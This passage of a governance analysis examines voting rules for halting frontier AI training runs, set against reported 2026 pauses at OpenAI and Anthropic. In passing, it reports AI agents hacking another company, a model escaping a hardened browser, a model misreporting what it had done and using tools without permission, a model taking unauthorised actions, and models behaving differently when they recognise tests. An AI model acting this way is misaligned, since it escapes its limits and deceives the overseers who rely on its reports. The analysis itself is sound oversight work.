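Regulators and funders would probably be too slow to stop a 60-day run, so the seven members would have to make the decision on day 20, using whatever voting rule they had agreed. Under a k-of-n rule, training halts when at least k of the n members call for it. Any member can halt the run alone if k = 1, while all seven have to agree if k = 7.

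Suppose the members review the latest checkpoint at intervals, and each decides separately whether to call for a halt. A missed danger occurs when the model is dangerous but fewer than k members call for a halt. A false alarm is one member's call for a halt when the model is harmless, and k false alarms at the same review cause a false halt.

If each member calls for a halt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them do so is

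P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

Each term is the chance that exactly j members call for a halt, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For example, there are 21 ways to choose two out of seven.

Say that each member spots a real danger with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. These figures are invented, but they show how the rules compare:

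| Members needed to halt | Dangers that lead to a halt (per cent) | False halts per harmless review (per cent) | Expected false halts in 20 harmless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 90.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 2.8 | Almost none | Almost none |

Requiring a second member to agree to a halt lowers detection by less than two percentage points and removes about 85 per cent of the false halts. Requiring all seven to agree makes the rule almost useless, even though each member spots more than half of the dangers.

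*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies the same arithmetic in firms. It compares committees with two extremes: a "polyarchy", where one approval is enough to accept a project, and a "hierarchy", where every level must approve it in turn. An evaluator is in a hierarchy if their request for a halt has to pass a team leader, a director and a board. If all four judge as well as the members above, only 13 per cent of real dangers (0.6⁴) will lead to a halt. A hierarchy also takes longer, because each level waits for the one below, while committee members can look at the evidence at the same time.

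With 20 reviews in 60 days, the members would get another chance every three days to catch a danger they had missed. Even the four-member rule would halt 92 per cent of dangerous runs within two reviews if members' errors were independent from one review to the next, but a member who overlooks a problem in one review will probably overlook it in the next.

### When everyone misses the same danger

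Members can also make the same mistakes. Suppose that no member can spot one danger in five, and that each member spots the rest with probability 0.75. Each still spots 60 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.75), but the any-one rule now catches only 80 per cent of dangers instead of 99.8. The four-member rule catches 74 per cent, slightly more than before. Letting one member act alone therefore gains only 6 percentage points over a majority vote, compared with 29 when errors are independent.

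Shared evaluations make this likely. If all seven institutions rely on one simulated water utility, and it leaves out the weakness the model could exploit, they will all see the same reassuring result. The model may also recognise the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of such awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were roughly a hundred to a thousand times as common in traditional alignment evaluations as in ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, seven institutions running that test will learn little more than one would.

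Using several AI models to grade the results is only a partial remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such question would have been expected. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

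n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For these judges φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. The seven members in the example have a correlation of 0.375 if one danger in five is invisible, which also makes them worth about 2.2 votes. Sentence puzzles are a long way from attacks on water systems, but the invented figure is at least not extreme.

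Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses.

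Choosing graders from different developers also doesn't help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false statement. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, so a consortium might gain more from one better test than from a more varied panel.

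Members can't detect an error they share by checking whether they disagree, because the error makes them agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that scores cannot reveal such an error without an outside reference. A consortium could use an independently built simulation as that reference.

Members can also raise false alarms together. If a fault in the test they share causes all seven to raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of harmless reviews, the four-member rule will produce false halts in about 2 per cent of those reviews, a hundred times the rate in the table. Requiring all seven members to agree would hardly reduce this.

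The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor design in which four sensors are divided between two channels, and the reactor shuts down when at least one sensor in each channel trips. A consortium could likewise require alarms from two groups of members that use different tests before stopping a run. This would prevent a fault in one group's test from halting the run by itself, but the run would also continue if only one group could detect a real danger.

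### When a lower k is worth its false halts

Lowering the number of members required to halt a run from k + 1 to k changes the result only when exactly k members call for a halt. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often that happens with a dangerous model and how often with a harmless one.

Let π be the chance that the model is dangerous at a given review, M the cost of missing the danger (over and above the cost of halting) and H the cost of a false halt. Let p and q be the chances that a member calls for a halt when the model is dangerous and when it is harmless. The lower requirement is better if

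π × M × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (1 − π) × H × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The number of ways to choose k members appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives the condition on the two costs:

M/H > [(1 − π)/π] × (q/p)ᵏ × [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose the model is dangerous at one review in a hundred, a false halt costs €1 million, and a missed danger costs €100 million. Lowering the threshold from three members to two prevents about €77,000 of expected harm per review and adds about €40,000 in false halts, so it is worthwhile. Lowering it from two to one prevents only another €17,000 of harm and adds €255,000 in false halts. The best rule is therefore to let any two of the seven members halt the run.

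Requiring two members to halt the run is best whenever a missed danger is between about 52 and 1,500 times as bad as a false halt, so the members do not need to agree on an exact ratio. Above that range, any member should be able to halt the run alone. A majority of four, which many committees would adopt by default, is best only if a missed danger is less than about twice as bad as a false halt.

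The answer is more sensitive to the assumption of independence. If one danger in five is invisible to every member and false alarms are unchanged, the any-one rule is justified only if a missed danger is at least about 25,000 times as bad as a false halt. The answer also depends on how common dangers are. If the model is dangerous at only one review in a thousand, and the harms of a missed danger and a false halt are as originally assumed, it is best to require three members to stop a run.

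Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived a way to calculate the best k directly. In the notation used here, it is the following number, rounded up:

K = (ln β − n ln r) / (ln t − ln r),

where β = (1 − π)H/(πM), r = (1 − p)/(1 − q) and t = p/q. For the seven members, K is 1.8, which confirms that two is best. If only the three hosts voted, the best k would be one, and in a consortium of twenty it would be six. This fits a general result of Sah and Stiglitz, that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the requirement should grow more slowly than the committee.

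The formula treats each review separately, so M is the harm from leaving the danger unaddressed until a later review catches it. That harm may be small if the next review is three days away and the weights are secure, but enormous if the model could escape in the meantime.

### The most alarmed member and the most confident one

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can act alone and everyone wants what is best for all. The members' estimates of an action's value differ by chance, and whoever has the highest estimate acts. A harmful action can therefore go ahead even if the members are right on average.

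If the action's true value is V and the members' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N members mistakenly favours a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ,

where F(x) is the chance that a member's error is below x. Suppose that releasing a model would do harm worth −1 on a scale where a typical error is also 1 (the standard deviation of a bell curve). Each member has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the release worthwhile. With seven members, the chance that at least one thinks so is 70 per cent. The chance that a majority does is 1.5 per cent.

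The same arithmetic applies to a run that any member can halt. If continuing is worth +1, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of the seven members will want to stop. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the same problem with the sign reversed, since the most alarmed member decides whether to halt, just as the most confident one decides whether to release.

Unlike a release, a halt can be undone. Bostrom and colleagues expect reversible actions to cause a milder form of the problem, in which the group wastes resources correcting mistakes and members may repeatedly undo one another's actions. A consortium thus has good reason to let a small number of members halt a run but require many to approve a release.

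This does not mean that a release should need all seven approvals. That rule would block 70 per cent of releases worth +1. Requiring five approvals would block only about 8 per cent of them, and would let through less than 0.2 per cent of releases worth −1. Withholding a model can also do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that if attackers find substitutes for a withheld model sooner than defenders do, the restriction mainly delays the defenders. In the example, the defenders might be water utilities that want to use the model to find their own weaknesses. The paper does not conclude that release is therefore right, since misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh the benefit.

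Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a member who is about to act alone should consider that they may be the outlier. Before halting a run, a member could ask why the other six are not alarmed. Their calm is some evidence that the model is safe, but only if they have studied the same results.

One objection is that people who acted against the majority have done much good, including making scientific advances and exposing official secrets. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour such people, though they suspect successes are easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites this concession as a reason to welcome unilateral action.

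Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often correct for the curse. For example, a chemist can safely be too hopeful about a new molecule because later drug testing will catch most of the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three categories.

### What it takes to restart

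The value of the right to halt a run depends on how long the halt is guaranteed to last. If two members can halt training but a majority can restart it the same afternoon, the majority effectively decides whether training continues. But long guaranteed halts can seriously delay a run if a single member can trigger them. Six false halts of two weeks each would add 84 days to a 60-day run.

Members can choose among three basic restart rules, which differ most when some members are absent or undecided:

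| Restart rule | If nobody decides | Who can keep the run halted |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Training resumes | Enough members to vote for an extension |
| Majority vote | Training stays halted | Any four of seven, including absent members |
| Consent of all | Training stays halted | Any one member |

If an extension also needs four votes and all seven members vote, automatic expiry and a majority vote give the same result. But suppose that two members miss the meeting and the others divide three to two in favour of staying halted. Under automatic expiry, training resumes because only three members voted to extend the halt. Under a majority rule, it stays halted because only two voted to resume. (EuroHPC's board also counts absent members towards the total.)

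Suppose the members are no better at judging the model after the halt than before it. If a restart needs a majority, a dangerous run resumes 29 per cent of the time and a harmless one almost always does. If it needs everyone's consent, a dangerous run resumes only 0.2 per cent of the time, but a harmless one stays halted 30 per cent of the time. Better evidence would improve decisions under both rules, so the members need to gather some during the halt.

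An expiry date that falls too early can defeat that purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development as a whole and finds that a useful pause must last long enough to make what follows safe. In one of its scenarios, that takes 35.5 months, but only 12 are available. Similarly, a 72-hour halt would achieve little if the evaluators needed two weeks to repeat their test and the run resumed before they finished.

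Longer halts could instead require the agreement of more members. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this for a single AI project: any employee may pause a run, longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board decides whether to resume. In a consortium, one member might be able to halt the run for a day, and three might be able to extend the halt to two weeks. Over 20 harmless reviews, the consortium would lose about seven days of training on average, compared with about twelve if any two members could impose a two-week halt. This rule would also interrupt 99.8 per cent of dangerous runs for at least a day, during which members who had seen nothing wrong could look again.

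Requiring everyone's consent to a restart can also lead members to agree despite their doubts. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that if jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals. A juror's vote to convict is decisive only if all the others also vote to convict, so the juror may defer to what they seem to know. A consortium member with doubts could similarly reason that its consent matters only if the other six have already judged the model safe, so it might as well agree. If several members reason this way, their unanimous consent is weak evidence that the model is safe.

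*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies that when jurors can talk to one another and a failure to agree leads to a mistrial, honest voting can be the best strategy and unanimity can outperform every other rule. Consortium members can also talk to one another, but a paused run may lose its machine time before they agree, whereas a deadlocked jury's case can go to a new trial.

A restart can also come with conditions, such as a fresh test every five days. The UN resolution that helped implement the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a model for enforcing them. Any one of the seven nations that negotiated the deal could end key provisions with thirty days' notice if it believed that another was not substantially complying (Galbraith, 2021). A consortium could let any member reimpose a halt if the others broke the conditions, but the notice would have to be hours instead of a month.

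### Rivals and silent members

Suppose now that one of the seven members has a rival model and calls for a halt at every review, whatever it believes. Under the any-one rule, the run can never get past a review. Under the two-member rule, one false alarm from the other six is enough to stop the run, and the rate of false halts rises from 4.4 to 26 per cent. Under the three-member rule, the rate is about 3 per cent. Such a member reduces by one the number of other members needed for a halt, so a consortium that expects this behaviour could raise k by one to compensate.

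A rule that requires every member's consent to restart is even more useful to a rival. After a single false alarm, raised in good faith, the rival could withhold its consent until the allocation expired. It could claim that safety was its only concern, and the other members could hardly prove otherwise.

Five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto, but the UN Charter, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council veto power*, requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on it. A consortium could similarly let a member with a competing project call a short halt but not vote on extending one. This would work badly if most members had competing projects, as research institutions often do.

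Peters's *Power, Procedures and Periphery* discusses the view that a permanent member of the UN Security Council breaches a duty when it uses its veto out of self-interest. The research organisation Security Council Report (2026) expects the veto to survive and recommends discouraging its misuse. A consortium could require any member that calls for a halt to supply evidence the others can test. It could also allow each member only one halt on its own per run, so that a rival acting alone could delay the project by no more than a day or so. But an honest member that had used its halt would need a partner to stop the run again.

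Heavier penalties would also discourage honest alarms. Someone who halts a three-month project over what turns out to be a software bug may expect to be blamed for it, while seven people who kept quiet can share the blame for a missed danger. If fear led each member to report only a third of the dangers it spotted, the any-one rule would catch 79 per cent of dangers, the two-member rule 42 per cent and the four-member rule 3 per cent. Silence therefore does the most damage to rules that require more members, which guard best against rivals.

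Hastings-Woodhouse points to laws that let employees refuse hazardous work without fear of retaliation. A consortium could give its evaluators similar protection and keep the names of those who voted for a halt confidential. Confidentiality would make it harder to recognise a rival's tactics, so one trusted person might need to see both the names and the reasons.

The consortium could also require every member to record a verdict at each review. If a missing verdict counted as a call for a halt, as a missing permit does in CERN's beam interlock, nobody could avoid responsibility by staying away. But each member would need a deputy, or someone on holiday could help to stop the run by accident.

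Seven favourable verdicts would not guarantee that the model was safe. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, far less often than nine independent judges would have been. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a unanimous verdict is the one to trust least if someone may have captured the panel. If all seven members approved a restart immediately after a serious alarm, it would be worth asking an outsider to repeat the test.

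## Does one central laboratory stop more reliably than a federation?

The director of a single laboratory can order a halt without the vote that the seven members need. If the seven institutions in the example had founded one laboratory, with its own staff, one data centre and one director, the evaluators would take the water-utility result to the director on day 20, and the director could tell an operator to cancel the job. No copy of the model would be training elsewhere, and every checkpoint would be on storage that the laboratory controls.

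But the director might decide that a single test proves nothing, and the run would continue at full speed. In the federation, a host that took the test seriously could withdraw a third of the computing power and let outsiders examine its copy of the checkpoint. An evaluator at the central laboratory who disagreed with the director could only appeal to the board or resign.

The chance of a complete halt depends on how many people must agree to it. Suppose each person with the power to stop a machine, when shown the result, independently does so with probability a. The central laboratory then halts with probability a. If three hosts train full copies, all three must agree, which has probability a³. If the model is split among them, any one of them can halt the run, and the probability is 1 − (1 − a)³. When a is 0.8, the probabilities are 80 per cent for the central laboratory, 51 per cent for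 full copies and 99 per cent for the split model.

A federation with full copies is therefore less likely than a central laboratory to stop completely, although there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one host leaves and slows the run. These figures hold only if the hosts decide independently. If the second and third hosts always follow the first, all three designs halt 80 per cent of the time.

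### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it stopped its training. After its agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed workloads one by one and let each resume once it met new security requirements. On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

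The company's reasons were the attack itself and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might qualify. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company could not rule this out, and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if abilities outpaced safety work.

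Firmer evidence came later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a test in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In another test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws, the model found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical. It had restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

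OpenAI thus slowed down on a suspicion and used the time to test it, as the evaluators in the example want to do. The evaluators would find it harder to make their case, because none of their models has attacked anyone. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so although Astra was not involved, few people at OpenAI can have thought the danger was imaginary.

### Who decided, and who could have overruled them

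OpenAI did not name the person who ordered the pause, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests that it was Altman or somebody acting for him. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designated person makes all final decisions about severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster".

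Only the board of directors ranks above Altman. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. If Altman had refused to pause, the board could have forced him to, but the advisory group could not have. The board could also have ended a pause it thought unnecessary.

The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August, OpenAI paused many of Astra's workloads but let others continue under its strictest security controls. This complied with the rule only if those controls counted as the required safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged whether they did. The company was rewriting the framework at the same time.

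A central laboratory can quickly replace a rule that no longer fits. OpenAI had good reason to do so, because its 2025 rules gave little detail on how to train a Critical model safely. But the same freedom lets a leader relax a rule just as it starts to constrain the laboratory. A host in a federation cannot change the joint agreement alone, though it may have to follow a bad agreement for the whole run.

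OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say publicly that it is doing so, the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

### Several vetoes inside one company

On 28 September OpenAI proposed spreading the power to stop training runs more widely. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants, though OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

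*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it announced them.

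If each of three leaders had a 0.8 probability of stopping a dangerous run, and they judged independently, at least one would stop it 99 per cent of the time, the same as in the federation with a split model. Independence is less plausible here because the three work for the same chief executive, probably see each other every week, and may have pay that depends on the company's success. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto, since the 2025 framework gave that office the final decision.

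The company does have a means of enforcement that a consortium lacks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would count this in their performance reviews. The coordinator in the example has no authority to review the performance of a foreign computing centre's director.

Under the guidelines, engineers should also track where a model's output goes, because models are often used to generate training data for other models or to grade their answers. Halting a faulty model does not remove its influence on models that have already learned from it. A single company can search its records for these uses, but a consortium would need the records of every member that had experimented with a checkpoint.

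### An hour to decide, 35 seconds to stop

OpenAI's monitoring system scans a model's internal activity while the model is working and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity seems to break an important security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. In August, OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity themselves if they could not establish this. Under the September guidelines, the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

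OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch connected to every research workload in which a model produces output. The switch stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if the switch itself fails, on the same principle as the beam interlock at CERN. If every step takes the maximum time allowed, just over an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the stop, and the switch accounts for about 1 per cent of that time.

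A federation could hardly match this. Each host could install such a switch, but someone would have to watch all three machines and have the authority to use all three switches. In the eduGAIN drill, some security contacts did not answer a message.

The comparison overstates how reliably a central laboratory can stop training in one respect, because Control Room acts on models that are producing output. Cutting off that output would stop reinforcement learning, which depends on it, but would not necessarily stop the first and longest stage of training, when a model mostly learns from existing text. A company can still cancel that job through its scheduler, as a host can.

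Central ownership also did not mean that OpenAI monitored everything. Before the summer, it concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimates that the wider monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. A director can commit that computing power for the whole laboratory, whereas three hosts might each hope that another would provide it.

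### The model that OpenAI shelved

After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and had not done. It was also more inclined to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

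Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons publicly, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to the company, not to Jain. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee decided whether to release a model. The advisory group made recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision.

This is good evidence that a company can withhold a nearly finished product over a fault that customers might have tolerated. It is weaker evidence about halting a training run, because OpenAI had already trained the model and spent the money. The company also said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable.

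Withholding was simple because OpenAI had the only copies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased weights. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also encrypted checkpoints and required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it internally. A laboratory that holds the only copies also has fewer to protect than seven members would. But a thief who breaks into that laboratory finds everything, and its leader would not need a partner's consent to release the weights.

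### Anthropic's pause, and the outsiders in the building

Anthropic stopped some training that summer too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it had reached the real internet.

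The public learned of this pause around the start of September. On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The statement and the pause may be consistent, since a company can pause to install safeguards. But outsiders could not tell how much training had stopped, or for how long, until Anthropic chose to tell them.

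Both companies have since involved more outside reviewers. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, to review its incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

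None of this gives an assessor the right to halt a run. An assessor who found that a model could attack water utilities would have to persuade OpenAI to stop the run, or publish the finding and hope that the board, the press or a regulator reacted. Even with a short publication delay, the finding could come out after the decision it was meant to influence.

A host in a federation can stop its own machine without asking anyone, but it may know little about what the coordinator's evaluators have found. The assessors are better informed but less able to stop a run. They can at least threaten publicity, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, had more to lose from a damaging report than most universities do.

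### What a joint public laboratory would change

Governments could set up a central laboratory, which would remove the commercial pressure without bringing back the three separate hosts. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a "CERN for AI", a European public laboratory for advanced AI research. If it copied CERN's division of powers, its director could stop any run, because the laboratory would own the computers and employ the operators. Visiting researchers could only ask for a stop, unless the laboratory gave them something like the permits that let CERN's experiments stop the beam. The member governments could replace the director, but they would probably meet too rarely to supervise a 60-day run.

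A centrally owned laboratory could let people other than its director stop a run. If it adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that any employee may call a short pause, an alarmed evaluator would have more power there than in either the company or the federation.

The governments would still have to decide how to weight their own votes. Large contributors usually want more votes than small ones, which can give one of them a veto. Suppose seven states hold 35, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the votes. If a halt needs a simple majority, the two largest can impose it together, while the other five, with 45 per cent, cannot. If it needs two thirds, the largest state can block a halt alone, because the others have only 65 per cent between them. If restarting also needs two thirds, that state can block a restart too.

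A lower threshold for halting would protect the small states. If members with a quarter of the votes could impose a halt, the largest state could do so alone, and the four smallest, with 30 per cent between them, could do so together. A state that had paid for over a third of the laboratory might find this hard to accept.

The laboratory's host country would have a further advantage, since its courts and ministries would have authority over the whole project. An export-control order like the American one of June 2026 could cut off every foreign member from the model, whereas in a federation it would apply to only one host. A government that wanted the model for its own security services could also press the laboratory to continue training, and there would be no host abroad that could refuse.

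In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare centralised and fragmented international governance of technology. Their subject is rule-making institutions, not laboratories, but much of the argument carries over. A central institution has more political weight and avoids duplicated work. It may also be slow and brittle, and it faces a dilemma over membership, because strict rules keep states away while weak rules achieve little. They conclude that design details matter most, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than having many institutions.

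For stopping a run, a joint laboratory's brittleness seems the more serious worry. If its director is negligent, every safeguard that depends on the director fails at once, whereas the hosts in a federation can still stop the run when their coordinator is negligent. The dilemma over membership is just as real for a federation, because any university asked to give its partners an off switch for its supercomputer may decide to stay out.

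Another objection is that a joint laboratory can stop only its own runs. If it halts on day 20 and three companies keep training similar models, the world is hardly safer. On this view, governments would do better to negotiate a treaty limiting dangerous training everywhere, and to spend the money on inspectors who check that laboratories obey it.

Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that inspectors need expertise that people gain by training large models. States may also be more willing to accept limits on their own companies in exchange for a share of a public model. And inspectors, like OpenAI's embedded assessors, can usually only report what they find, whereas a laboratory's operators can stop the machine. These are reasons to think a laboratory could usefully support a treaty, but not that it could replace one, and building the laboratory first might add another competitor to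 the race.

### Pausing together without merging

Separate laboratories could also agree to stop at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are told and pause their own related work. They analyse the danger, add protections, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

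The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract among the developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. Alaga and Schuett consider it promising but warn that competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. With a single auditor, a flaw in the tests could affect the results for every developer.

A joint pause appeals to companies because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A developer with an eight-week lead that pauses for two weeks has six weeks left. If its rivals pause for the same two weeks, the lead stays at eight. This reasoning holds only if each company can check that the others have stopped. Otherwise, each company does best by promising to pause and secretly continuing.

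In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose office would hold one of the vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Anthropic later called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, where "lawful" may well refer to competition law.

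OpenAI has since gone further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a post by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would judge when a model is near a limit by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. It did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

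These statements are encouraging, but a company gives up little by supporting a mechanism that does not exist yet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step and that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Laboratories that pause by agreement are much like three hosts with full copies of a model, since none can stop another's run. If four developers each independently had an 80 per cent chance of honouring a pause, all four would stop only 41 per cent of the time. A law that bound them all, or reliable checks on one another's machines, would raise that figure more than further letters would.

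### The designs side by side

The table compares a company, a joint public laboratory and a federation like the one in the example, in which three hosts train full copies. "Pressure" means pressure to continue a run that should stop.

| | Company | Joint public laboratory | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | About an hour from warning to stop, if monitors detect the problem | Similar if the director decides, much slower if governments vote | Minutes at one host, possibly weeks at all three |
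| **Independence** | Internal reviewers share an employer; outside assessors can only report | Governments can question the director, but staff share an employer | Separate employers, though members may rely on the same test |
| **Visibility** | The whole run, where the company pays for monitoring | The whole run, on the same condition | Each host sees its own machine and depends on others for the rest |
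| **Custody of weights** | One organisation | One organisation, unless members demand copies | A full copy at every host |
| **Resistance to pressure** | Weak against competitors and investors, unless rivals pause too | Better against competitors, weak against the host country's government | One host can resist and leave, but the others can continue |

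## What should a consortium agree before training starts?

Consortium members can gain some of a central laboratory's speed by agreeing in advance who may order a halt and what each host must then do. In an EU project, these terms naturally belong in the consortium agreement, a contract among the members that supplements the grant. Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, explains in *DESCA Model Grant Agreement published* that most EU research projects must have such an agreement, but that the European Commission endorses no particular text. Many projects start from DESCA, a model agreement that European research organisations maintain together. *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), a notice from the Bavarian research funding centre BayFOR, calls it the "de facto standard".

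### What members usually sign

DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) gives each member one vote in a general assembly. Two thirds of the members must attend, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast. In the seven-member example, a halt needs five votes if all the members vote, or four if only five attend. The *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* (April 2026), a contract for an unrelated project, has the same majorities and deadlines.

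A member can veto a decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its own work, costs or other legitimate interests. A member that had committed its budget to the model could probably veto a halt on those grounds. The evaluators' institution could not use its veto to stop the run, because continuing does not require a decision.

The coordinator chairs the assembly and circulates the papers. DESCA forbids it to act on behalf of the other members unless the contract explicitly allows this, so it cannot order a halt between meetings.

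### How long a halt takes by vote

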